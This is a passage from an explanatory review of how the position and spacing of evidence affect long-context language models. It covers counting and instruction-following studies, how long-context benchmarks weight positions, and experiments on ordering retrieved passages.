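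Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, tested position and spacing separately. Their benchmark, LongPiBench, has about ten relevant pieces in each input. In one set of tests, they kept the ten pieces together and moved them as a block through 16 positions. In the other, they spread the pieces out in 16 steps, from adjacent to evenly spaced across the whole input. One task was to list every row of a long table that matched a given country. These are the percentages of matching rows that some of the models found, with inputs of 32,000 tokens:

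| Model | Block at its worst position | Rows adjacent | Rows one step apart | Rows evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.0 | 100 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 | 100 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5 | 100 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 | 99.5 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 | 95.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 |

Moving the block made little difference to the commercial models and the largest open ones, but separating the rows lowered all their scores. Using a larger model helped more with moving the block than with separating the rows. Qwen2.5-14B handled the moved block far better than Qwen2.5-7B, but its score still fell by 40 points when the rows were no longer adjacent.

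Tian and colleagues describe this as an effect of distance. For most of these models, though, the largest drop came at the first step, when only about 240 tokens separated neighbouring rows. Qwen2.5-14B did no worse when the gaps were fifteen times as long. This may be because a model that finds one row of a block can easily find the others, while scattered rows require ten separate searches. The test may therefore measure the effect of the number of searches more than that of the distance between rows. It also used only 15 to 20 hand-written examples per task. On a coding task, scores varied by up to 27 points from one spacing to another without a clear trend.

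Distance seems to matter more when a model has to combine facts. *Lost in the Distance* (2025) compared the effect of unrelated text between two related facts with that of unrelated text at the edges of the input. Accuracy fell sharply as the text between the facts grew, but text at the edges had little effect, so input length can't be the main cause. *Lost-in-Distance* (2025) found a similar effect of distance in questions about networks, such as which connections two points share. A model faces the same kind of problem when it has to combine the lawyer's clause with its distant definition.

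### Naming the majority among 2,000 items

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, studied a task in which every item is relevant. They gave fifteen models 2,000 short, numbered items, 1,100 with one label and 900 with another, and asked which label was more common. The items did not show their labels, so the models had to work them out. There were five versions of the task:

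- whether the answer to a school maths problem is odd or even
- whether a text names a person or a place
- whether a tweet contains "the" once or more than once
- whether a phrase from a film review is positive or negative
- whether "java" means the island or the programming language.

The researchers kept only items that two of the models had classified correctly when given one at a time. A margin of 200 items should also leave plenty of room for error. If a model classified each item with 90 percent accuracy and its errors were independent, it would assign about 1,080 items to the majority label, with a standard deviation of 13. It would get the majority wrong only if that count fell six standard deviations below its expected value. Chen and colleagues put the chance of this at about one in a billion.

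They then presented the same items in seven orders:

| Order | Arrangement of the 2,000 items |
|---|---|
| Random | Both labels shuffled together |
| Majority first | 1,100 majority, 900 minority |
| Majority last | 900 minority, 1,100 majority |
| Majority in the middle | 450 minority, 1,100 majority, 450 minority |
| Majority at the edges | 550 majority, 900 minority, 550 majority |
| Alternating, extra items in the middle | 900 alternating, 200 majority, 900 alternating |
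| Alternating, extra items at the edges | 100 majority, 1,800 alternating, 100 majority |

A model that took every item into account would give the same answer each time. None of the fifteen came close. In these results, accuracy and the first gap cover only runs that produced a usable answer, while the last column counts the other runs as wrong. Accuracies and failure rates are in percent and gaps in percentage points:

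| Model | Accuracy | Best-worst gap | Runs without a usable answer | Gap over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7 | 40.0 | 1.1 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.8 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.6 | 50.0 | 88.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 75.5 | 61.7 | 33.7 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.2 | 51.3 | 10.4 | 53.3 |
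| Gemma 4 26B | 64.0 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.0 | 67.4 | 10.7 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0 | 43.5 | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0 | 90.0 | 2.2 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.3 | 55.9 | 1.5 | 56.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 6.7 |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, had a 40-point gap. Models generally did best with the majority first, and over half did worst with it in the middle.

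### How far the result holds

The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 mean little because these models usually reached the limit of 20,000 output tokens before answering. Chen and colleagues left them out of their later analyses. To test whether the limit also caused the order effect, they reran Qwen3.6-35B with a limit of 100,000 tokens. The share of runs without a usable answer fell from 33.7 to 1.1 percent, but the gap narrowed only from 61.7 to 50.0 points. The limit therefore explains most of this model's missing answers but not its sensitivity to order.

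Chance inflates these gaps too. Each fixed order had only 30 runs per model (five tasks, two choices of majority label and three selections of items), and the random order had 90. Even if order had no effect, a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy would show an average gap of a little under 20 points between the best and worst of seven orders, assuming independent runs. Gemini's observed gap is about twice that, and it was 40 points in each of the three selections of items. It is also unlikely that so many models would do best with the same order by chance.

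Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test on three of the models. For two of the tasks, they reshuffled the items within each label 50 times while keeping the block arrangement, which gave 150 runs for each combination of task, majority label and order. Qwen3-4B scored 100 percent when the majority label came first and close to zero when it came in the middle or last. No result differed significantly from the original experiment.

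The order effect was still visible with only 100 items, and with splits as uneven as 90 to 10. It tended to grow as the list got longer and the split more even. Three alternative prompts, tested on three models, still left gaps of 43 to 74 points. One stressed that the answer must account for every item, another suggested counting in batches, and the third had the model write its own instructions first.

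The block orders are extreme, since real collections seldom arrive with one label in a solid block, although reviews sorted by star rating would come close. Random orders seem much safer. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), tested sixteen models on similar tasks and found that reshuffling the items at random had little effect on success. But those models had to give an exact total, so missing one item anywhere in the input could make the answer wrong. Success fell below 20 percent with 2,000 items whatever their order, and the number of items mattered more than the length of the input. For a lawyer with randomly ordered contracts, the number of contracts may therefore matter more than their order.

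### Why reasoning does not ensure that a model reads everything

Li and colleagues found that reasoning models can have nearly flat position curves when one passage holds the answer. The model can stop searching once it finds a passage that answers the question, and writing out the candidates may help it compare them. When the task is to count items, the model has to judge every one, and a reader can't tell from the count alone whether it skipped any.

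Judging every item also takes many tokens. A 20,000-token limit allows ten tokens for each of 2,000 items, enough for a name and a label but not for solving a maths problem. In one run, Qwen3.6-Plus skimmed the first few hundred items, labelled items 453 to 1,954 one by one, then ran out of tokens and gave the wrong answer.

Judging only a sample of the items takes less work, but the result then depends on their order. Suppose a model reads only the first 200 items and classifies them perfectly. It would identify the majority correctly about 92 percent of the time if the items were in random order, always if the majority items came first, and never if they came in the middle or last. Incomplete coverage alone could therefore change accuracy by 100 percentage points.

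The models' written reasoning suggests that something like this happens. Chen and colleagues read all 222 reasoning traces behind wrong answers from four reasoning models. In 72 percent, the trace mainly covered consecutive items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200. In one case, gpt-oss-120b went through the 550 people at the start of a list, reached the first few places and treated the remaining 1,450 items as places too. The last 550 were also people, so it gave the wrong majority.

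Other traces show that spot checks don't always help. Qwen3.6-35B solved the first 40 maths problems in an alternating list and inferred that the labels were perfectly tied. It then checked every 50th problem, including four in the middle block that broke the pattern, but still answered that there was a tie.

Across all 822 usable runs of the four models, 82 percent of traces included fewer than a quarter of the item numbers, yet most of those runs gave the right answer. A shortcut can therefore go unnoticed until someone changes the order of the items.

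This evidence is limited because a model may process items that its trace does not mention. Missed items also don't explain every error. With the 100,000-token limit, Qwen3.6-35B mentioned every item number in 117 runs, but only 78 percent of its answers in those runs were correct. A model can mention an item and still misclassify it or fail to add it to the right total.

The order effect also appears in models that do not reason in writing. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each item influenced the choice of label in Qwen3-4B and the two Gemma models, which answered without a reasoning mode. Influence was below average across much of the middle and highest near the start for Qwen3-4B and near the end for the Gemma models. These are correlations, but they broadly match the orders in which each model did well. The researchers suggest separating classification from counting, which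 ordinary software could do, but they did not test this.

### Choosing from a long list

Choosing the best item from a list also requires a model to consider every item. Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, had five open models search for the material with the best value of a given property. At each step, a model saw the results so far and a randomly ordered list of the remaining candidates, and chose one to test next. All five models ran with reasoning switched off.

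One list contained 312 steels in random order, so at least half of a model's choices in the steps the researchers analysed should have come from beyond the first 100 places. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose almost nothing from there. Gemma 4 31B chose from a wider part of the list, though it also favoured certain places. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 88 steps on average to find the strongest steel, compared with 44 for Gemma 4 31B and 159 for random choice. The repeated shuffling probably reduced the effect, because a steel near the end of one list could appear near the top of the next. A recruiter who gives a model 300 applicants in one fixed order would not get this benefit.

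Demir and colleagues also tried a tournament, in which the model picked a winner from each batch of 20 candidates and then chose among the winners. DeepSeek-V4-Flash now needed only 33 steps to find the strongest steel, but Gemma 4 31B needed 78, far more than before. Results on the other three tasks were also mixed. Short lists limit the effect of position, but they also prevent a model from comparing all the candidates at once.

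### Lists of instructions

Every item also matters in a list of instructions, but the evidence for position bias in such lists is weak. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) gave open models from 2023 and 2024 up to ten instructions for one response, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. The models followed fewer of them as the list grew, but the researchers found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and whether the models followed it. The models generally followed instructions in the middle at least as often as the first or last.

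*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports a similar result for fifteen models given up to twelve instructions in random order. The correlation between an instruction's position and whether the model followed it averaged only 0.029 in absolute value. A correlation can miss a dip in the middle, because a symmetrical U has no overall trend, but Elder and colleagues looked at middle instructions directly and found no general dip. In Vasileva's tests, the number of instructions mattered much more than their position. Once there were seven instructions, even GPT-5.5, the strongest model, followed all of them less than half the time.

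*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang et al., 2026) reports primacy and recency effects in a test with up to 20 instructions. Some of these results are hard to interpret because the measure combines lists of different lengths. Scores for the first instruction come from every list, while scores for the fifteenth come only from lists of at least 15. Suppose a model follows 90 percent of instructions in lists of up to ten and 70 percent in longer lists, regardless of their position. If all lengths from 1 to 20 are equally common, it will score 80 percent on first instructions and 70 percent on fifteenth ones, which looks like a primacy effect. Combining lengths could therefore exaggerate primacy, but it can't explain why some models did better on late instructions.

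Length may explain the difference from the 2,000-item task. A dozen instructions fill a paragraph or two, so a model has little text to skip, and the difficulty is satisfying all of them in one response. So these results don't show whether a model would follow an instruction on page 45 of a 90-page document as reliably as one on page 2.

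## How standard long-context benchmarks handle position

A benchmark score is a weighted average over positions, even if nobody chose the weights. Let w(*p*) be the share of questions whose relevant passage is at place *p*. The score is then

S = Σ w(*p*) A(*p*)

where the sum covers every place and the shares add up to 1. The position curve A(*p*) describes the model, but w(*p*) describes the test, which is why two tests with equally hard questions can rank the same models differently.

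The twenty-passage results that Liu and colleagues published in 2023 contain a complete reversal. These are the accuracies of three models in percent:

| Model | Relevant passage 1st | Relevant passage 10th | Average of the five tested places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 53.8 | 61.1 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 55.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

Suppose a test used only the first and tenth places, with a share *w* of the questions having the relevant passage first. GPT-3.5-Turbo beats Claude-1.3 by 15.9 points at the first place and loses by 3.0 at the tenth, so it leads overall when

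15.9*w* > 3.0(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* has to exceed 0.16. At *w* = 0.14, Claude-1.3 comes first, LongChat-13B second and GPT-3.5-Turbo last. At *w* = 0.18 the order is exactly the opposite. All three scores are within half a point of each other at both values, so the ranking means little there. But the gaps widen quickly on either side, and a test whose designers did not control *w* could fall anywhere.

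An equal average over five evenly spaced positions puts GPT-3.5-Turbo 3.1 points ahead of Claude-1.3, but it gives the first position a fifth of the weight even though it is only one of twenty. Using linear interpolation to estimate the untested positions and averaging over all twenty reduces the lead to 1.5 points. If only the first passage benefits from being at the start, so that positions two to four score the same as position five, the lead is less than half a point, which is smaller than the standard error of about one point in each accuracy.

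An average score is also a poor guide to accuracy at the worst position. If a test weights *n* positions equally and the model averages S, its accuracy at the worst position can be as low as 1 − *n*(1 − S), or zero if that number is negative. With five positions and an average of 95 percent, accuracy at the worst position could be 75 percent. With 26 positions, a model could miss every question at one of them and still average 96 percent.

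### Tests that sweep the evidence through the input

The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt released in 2023, sets w(*p*) deliberately. The tester inserts a sentence into a long run of unrelated essays and asks the model for the fact in that sentence, then repeats this at a range of depths and input lengths. This gives a grid of accuracies, one for each combination of depth and length, so each row is a position curve at one length.

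A grid needs many questions because they are divided among its cells. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, used a grid of 125 instances with documents of 16,000 to about 500,000 tokens. If such a grid had five depths and five lengths, each cell would hold five instances, and one mistake would lower that cell's accuracy by 20 points.

The other weakness is that the task is easy. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested seventeen models in *RULER* and found nearly perfect accuracy on the plain version. In a typical example, the needle gives "the special magic number for long-context" and the question repeats that phrase, so the model only has to match it. A flat curve near 100 percent therefore shows only that the model can match words at any depth.

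*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by using needles and questions that share almost no vocabulary, so a model has to know how the two are related. In the lawyer's contract, this would be like asking about the notice period for termination when the text reads "the customer may walk away half a year after writing to us". At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve models tested scored less than half of their short-input accuracy.

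The test places each needle at 26 equally spaced positions, a much finer sweep than the five used in 2023. But its headline score is the average over those positions at each length, and the paper gives position curves for only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Every full run of the test produces the data for a 26-point curve, so reporting the missing curves would require no extra runs.

These averages also determine each model's "effective length", which the official repository for Adobe Research's *NoLiMa* benchmark lists. It is the longest input at which a model's score stays at or above 85 percent of its score on short texts. GPT-4.1 has an effective length of 16,000 tokens, because it averages 84.9 percent there and its threshold is 82.5. But a model could reach that average with 90 percent accuracy at twenty of the 26 places and 68 percent at the other six. A user whose evidence was at one of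 those six would then get accuracy below the benchmark's threshold, even though the input was within the model's effective length.

A score by length can't settle claims about remedies either. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa scores for two small models with and without a change to how they encode position. These are the averages in percent:

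| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmodified | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, modified | 56.5 | 54.9 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, unmodified | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, modified | 38.0 | 33.2 | 20.9 | 8.3 |

The gains are large, but a method that helped equally at every depth would produce the same table as one that fixed low scores in the middle of the context. Readers would need scores by depth to tell the two methods apart.

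The same paper also shows how much the choice of task matters. The unmodified Qwen3-4B scored 75.4 percent on a 32,000-token question-answering test, but only 4.0 percent on NoLiMa. A score that low leaves little room for accuracy to vary with position.

HELMET, a benchmark with seven categories of tasks that resemble real applications, included a relocation test that placed the evidence at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The models mostly favoured text near the end, and they often did better with the evidence in the middle than at the start. Averaging over the six depths would have hidden this pattern. The models were from 2024, when many had context windows of 128,000 tokens, so their weakness at the start agrees with what Veseli and colleagues later found in nearly full windows. This weakness may not carry over to models with windows of a million tokens.

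### Tests that scatter the evidence and report one number

RULER is a set of thirteen synthetic tasks. Eight are variations on the needle test, with more needles or harder distractors. In one, the model must follow a chain of variables (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2) whose links are spread through the text. In two, it must find the most common words in a long list. In the last two, it must answer a question when the paragraphs containing the answer are mixed with others from the same dataset. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues ran 500 examples of each task at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

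A model's RULER score at each length is its average over all thirteen tasks, but position means different things across those tasks. The simplest needle tasks have one relevant position, and the variable chain has several. In the word-counting tasks, position has no clear meaning because the answer depends on the entire list. The RULER paper lists the lack of control over position first among its limitations and states that it gives no results by depth.

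RULER does let readers see how weighting affects a ranking, because it treats length with more care. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues calculated two overall scores for each model, one that gave more weight to long inputs and one that gave more weight to short ones. These are four of the seventeen models, with scores in percent and ranks in brackets:

| Model | More weight on long inputs | More weight on short inputs |
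|---|---|---|
| GLM4 (9B) | 88.0 (3rd) | 91.7 (6th) |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 85.5 (4th) | 93.7 (3rd) |
| Yi (34B) | 84.8 (6th) | 90.1 (10th) |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 79.6 (9th) | 92.3 (4th) |

Qwen2 drops from fourth to ninth when long inputs get more weight. The paper publishes the score at each length, so readers who know how long their documents are can choose suitable weights for length, but they can't do the same for position.

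Later users of RULER have kept its format. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports one combined score at each of three lengths, up to 32,768 tokens. It also includes models whose windows are too small for the longer inputs, and truncates those inputs to fit. A model can then find the needle only if it is in the part that remains. Suppose a model with an 8,000-token window takes a 16,000-token test with one needle per input, and the needle positions are spread evenly across the inputs. Truncation removes half the needles, so even a model that found every remaining one would score about 50 percent. In the formula, A(*p*) is zero for every position in the missing half. The published score would look like a weakness on long inputs, although truncation would have caused every wrong answer.

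In multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR), the evidence is hidden in a conversation. Mai and Attia describe OpenAI's version in *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard. The input is a long invented conversation in which a user asks a model for many pieces of writing, and several of the requests are identical. At the end, the model under test must reproduce one of the pieces, such as the second poem about tapirs. It scores zero if its answer doesn't begin with a given string of random characters. Otherwise, a program scores how closely the answer matches the requested piece.

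Position is hard to isolate in this task because it is tied to the number in the question. If eight identical requests are scattered at random, the second is on average 22 percent of the way through the conversation and the seventh is 78 percent of the way through. To identify the seventh poem, the model also has to keep track of the six before it. A lower score on the seventh than on the second could come from its position, the counting or both. The scoring rule also adds some noise, because a model that returns the wrong tapir poem still gets credit for any text it shares with the right one. The floor is therefore above zero and may differ from one question to the next.

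The HELM leaderboard combines MRCR with RULER's two question-answering tasks and two tasks from ∞Bench, using 100 examples per task. Even if it reported where the evidence was in each example, dividing a task into five depth bands would leave 20 examples per band, and an accuracy near 50 percent would have a standard error of 11 points. Only a very large difference between the start and the middle would be detectable.

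Its length limit also complicates comparisons between models. Mai and Attia capped inputs at 128,000 tokens, but they counted each space-separated string as one token, so the cap is close to 128,000 words. At Belcak and colleagues' rate of 1.33 tokens per English word, the longest inputs would come to about 170,000 ordinary tokens. The ten models on the leaderboard had windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens, so an input of that length could fill 57 percent of the smallest window and 2 percent of the largest. If the position curve changes shape once a window is more than half full, as Veseli and colleagues found for some models, the leaderboard compares models at different points in that change.

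All these tests keep the question in a fixed position, which is rarely mentioned when results are reported. In RULER's needle tasks and in MRCR, the question comes at the end. Zhang and colleagues show that a test that always puts the question last can miss a large drop in accuracy at other positions. In their maths experiment, which surrounded each problem with 64,000 tokens of solved problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96 percent of the problems placed at the end and 8 percent of those placed in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 100 percent at the end and 68 percent in the middle.

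Testing with the question at the end suits a lawyer who pastes in a contract and types a question underneath, but not someone who gives a model a long email thread with the actual request in the middle.

### Tests built on natural documents

The designers of a synthetic test can put the evidence anywhere in the context. In a real report or novel, the writer decided where each fact went, usually long before anyone thought of a question about it.

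LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions, mostly on natural material, with inputs of 8,000 to about two million words. They cover single documents, groups of documents, long dialogues, code and structured data such as tables. AA-LCR, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 100 human-written questions about sets of real documents, including company reports, legal documents and government consultations. The sets average 100,000 tokens, and answering requires several steps of reasoning across the documents. LOONG has 1,600 questions on financial reports, legal cases and academic papers. Answering one typically requires evidence spread across several complete documents.

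∞Bench combines both approaches. It has twelve tasks and 3,946 examples, averaging about 200,000 tokens each. Some tasks hide a passkey at controlled positions. Others use English novels with the main characters renamed, so that a model can't answer just by remembering the book. These include answering multiple-choice questions about the plot and summarising it. The designers did not control where the evidence for the multiple-choice questions appears, and a summary draws on the whole book, so it has no single position to record.

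Zhang and colleagues audited eleven long-context benchmarks in 2026. They found that retrieval tests often control position, but reasoning tests rarely do. None of the eleven controlled the task's position, the surrounding text and the length together for reasoning. Some benchmarks, including LongBench, L-Eval, LooGLE and SCROLLS, use whatever positions occur in their source documents. BABILong, which hides short facts in the text of books and asks questions that require combining them, is a partial exception, but position is a side issue in its design.

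That audit covered whether benchmarks control position, not where the evidence appears. On the second question, the closest work that Zhang and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Buchmann and colleagues of six datasets in which models have to point to their evidence. Response quality tended to fall when the evidence came later in the document. To find w(*p*) for LongBench v2, someone would have to mark the evidence for each of the 503 questions, and many answers would have several pieces of evidence in different places.

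The unknown weights could change which model scores higher. Research papers state their main findings in the abstract, and many contracts put their definitions near the front, so a benchmark built from such documents may draw much of its evidence from the start. At the 2023 accuracies, GPT-3.5-Turbo would score 6.5 points higher than Claude-1.3 if 50% of the questions had their evidence in the first passage and the rest had it in the tenth. If only 10% had their evidence in the first passage, GPT-3.5-Turbo would score 1.1 points lower than Claude-1.3.

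Marking the evidence would still not produce a true position curve, because the early and late evidence would belong to different questions, which may not be equally hard. The same doubt applies to the United Nations reports in *MGAL* and to the study by Buchmann and colleagues.

However, natural documents have an advantage over synthetic tests. If a benchmark's documents resemble the lawyer's contracts, its w(*p*) may also resemble the lawyer's. In that case, the benchmark's average predicts the lawyer's overall accuracy better than an equal sweep would. The RULER paper recommends against preferring its synthetic tasks to more realistic ones.

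### What the published scores cover

Some companies publish very little on these tests. Zhang and colleagues found no well-known long-context benchmarks in the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The tables led with coding and agent tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, for example, lists 80.6 percent on a test of fixing software bugs and 83.4 percent on a test of finding information on the web.

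Two of the companies published long-context scores elsewhere. DeepSeek reports 51.5 percent on LongBench v2 for V4-Pro, but only for the base model. GLM-5.1's documentation includes needle and RULER results for a smaller, nine-billion-parameter model that its developers used to compare attention designs. Neither company's scores are for its released assistant, and post-training can change where a model is weak, as it did for the DeepSeek models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

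NoLiMa's repository has scores for more widely used models, though its latest listed update is from July 2025 and it can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. These are averages in percent on the standard test:

| Model | Short texts | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
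| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.4 | 64.7 | 41.0 | 16.4 |

Adobe Research used 11 positions instead of 26 at the two longest lengths, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. If a model's accuracy varies with position, this change alone can shift its average slightly, as it did with the five positions used in 2023, but it can't explain losses this large.

Reasoning models took a separate version with the ten hardest pairs of needle and question:

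| Model | Short texts | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 74.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1 | 73.9 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| o1 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 60.1 | 31.1 |

Writing out a chain of reasoning therefore did not keep these models accurate as the input grew. The table has no scores by position, so we can't tell whether it flattened their position curves. At 32,000 tokens, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score a tenth of a point apart, but one might be weak in the middle and the other at the start, or both might be equally mediocre everywhere. Moving a clause could help the lawyer in the first case but not in the second.

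Newer models increasingly work as agents that read a document in pieces, which raises another difficulty. Belcak and colleagues tested GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 on several of the benchmarks described here, including LongBench v2, AA-LCR and RULER at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. For long documents, they put only the instructions and the task in the model's first message and supplied the document as a file, which the model used commands to open or search. They found that keeping the context short, by regularly replacing the history with a condensed version, reduced accuracy little or not at all.

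A clause's depth in the file then no longer determines its position in the model's input. If an agent searches for "termination" and the command returns a clause from page 45, that clause becomes the newest text in the context. The agent could still miss a clause that uses other words, or stop reading too early. Those failures might also depend on where the clause is in the file, but they would be failures of search rather than of attention to a long input.

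The meaning of a score on RULER or LongBench v2 depends on how the model received the text. A score from an agent that searches the text may be a good forecast for a lawyer whose software lets the model search a contract, but it is much less useful for predicting the results when the lawyer pastes all ninety pages into a chat window.

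## Retrieval systems with real search results

Most relocation tests plant a single relevant passage, but a real search may return several or none, often along with passages that only look relevant. The retriever's ranking usually determines where each passage appears in the prompt. A position effect that is clear with one planted passage may therefore be larger, smaller or absent in a RAG system.

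In a first test in 2023, Liu and colleagues gave models increasing numbers of passages that a retriever had found for questions from Natural Questions. The models' accuracy levelled off long before the retriever stopped finding new answers. Going from 20 to 50 passages raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3. Liu and colleagues suggested moving relevant passages closer to the start, or retrieving fewer passages.

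This experiment did not vary the order of the passages, so position is only one possible reason for the plateau. The extra passages also add distractors, and the models may have been able to give some of the answers in those passages without retrieval. Results from later studies differ on whether there is a plateau. Vladika and Matthes (2025), in *On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that answers improved with up to 15 snippets and then stagnated or got worse. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 5 to 100 passages, and most of their eleven models generally kept improving as the number grew.

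### How misleading a passage is

In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of passage order directly. They also studied where distractors appear, because a position that helps a model use the right passage might also make a wrong one more harmful.

To score distractors, they used a measure from earlier work by Amiraz and colleagues. The model receives a question *q* and a single passage *p*, and must either answer from the passage or reply "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of the passage is

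DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

where P is the probability that the model declines to answer. Declining is the right response to a passage without the answer, so a harmless distractor scores close to 0. Cuconasu and colleagues called a distractor hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2.

One question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The accepted answer is 2002, the year of the Winter Games in Salt Lake City. A passage about the Summer Olympics, which lists American host cities up to Atlanta in 1996, scored 0.98 for Qwen2.5-7B, while one about Chicago's Olympic bids scored 0.19.

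### Moving the relevant passage and the distractor

The controlled test placed one relevant passage at different positions among weak distractors. It used 500 questions from each of three factual question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, the last of which covers obscure people and things. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, varying by up to about 5 points across positions.

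Cuconasu and colleagues then moved a hard distractor through a set of weak ones, with no relevant passage. The curve for the distracting effect of the whole set was again U-shaped. The effect was 36 to 44 percent when the hard distractor was near the start or end, and 28 to 34 percent when it was in the middle. The three Llama models they tested had flatter accuracy curves than Qwen2.5-7B but generally showed the same U shape for distractors.

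The next test combined the two kinds of passage. These are Qwen2.5-7B's accuracies in percent with five passages:

| Place of the hard distractor | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hard distractor | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| 3rd | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| 5th | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Adding one hard distractor lowered scores by 5 to 8 points, more than the 3.7-point gap between the best and worst positions for the relevant passage. The distractor usually lowered scores more in fifth position than in third, but not when the relevant passage was fourth.

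On the Olympics question, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1996 when the relevant passage was second and the Summer Olympics passage was fifth. When the researchers moved the Summer Olympics passage to third and left the relevant passage in place, the model correctly answered 2002.

### Five ways to order real search results

For the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues took 1,500 new questions from the same collections and gave the models the top five or ten passages from a real search of Wikipedia. Their strongest search system combined an embedding model called BGE with a re-ranker, a second model that re-scores the first 25 results. They arranged the passages in five ways:

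- **Ranked:** the best match comes first.
- **Reversed:** the best match comes last, next to the question.
- **Random:** the passages are in random order.
- **Relevance:** the best matches go where the relevant passage had worked best in the controlled test.
- **Distraction:** the best matches go where a hard distractor had done the least harm.

These are the accuracies in percent with five passages, with the gap between the best and worst orders in percentage points. The floor is the average accuracy on the three collections without any passages:

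| Model | Floor | Ranked | Reversed | Random | Relevance | Distraction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.1 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 1.1 |

None of the orders differed significantly from the random one. With ten passages from the same search system, even the best order was not significantly better than random for any of the four models. Cuconasu and colleagues found one exception, in which Qwen2.5-7B, with ten passages and no re-ranker, scored 71.0 percent with the relevance order and 68.9 percent with the random order. They made dozens of comparisons, so chance could easily have produced one such result.

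### Why a better order gains so little

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the small differences to two effects that cancel out. Putting the top results in the positions the model uses best increases the influence of both relevant and misleading passages. A good retriever returns both because hard distractors also closely match the question. With BGE and the re-ranker, 66 percent of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten, compared with 51 percent for BM25, a simpler method that matches words.

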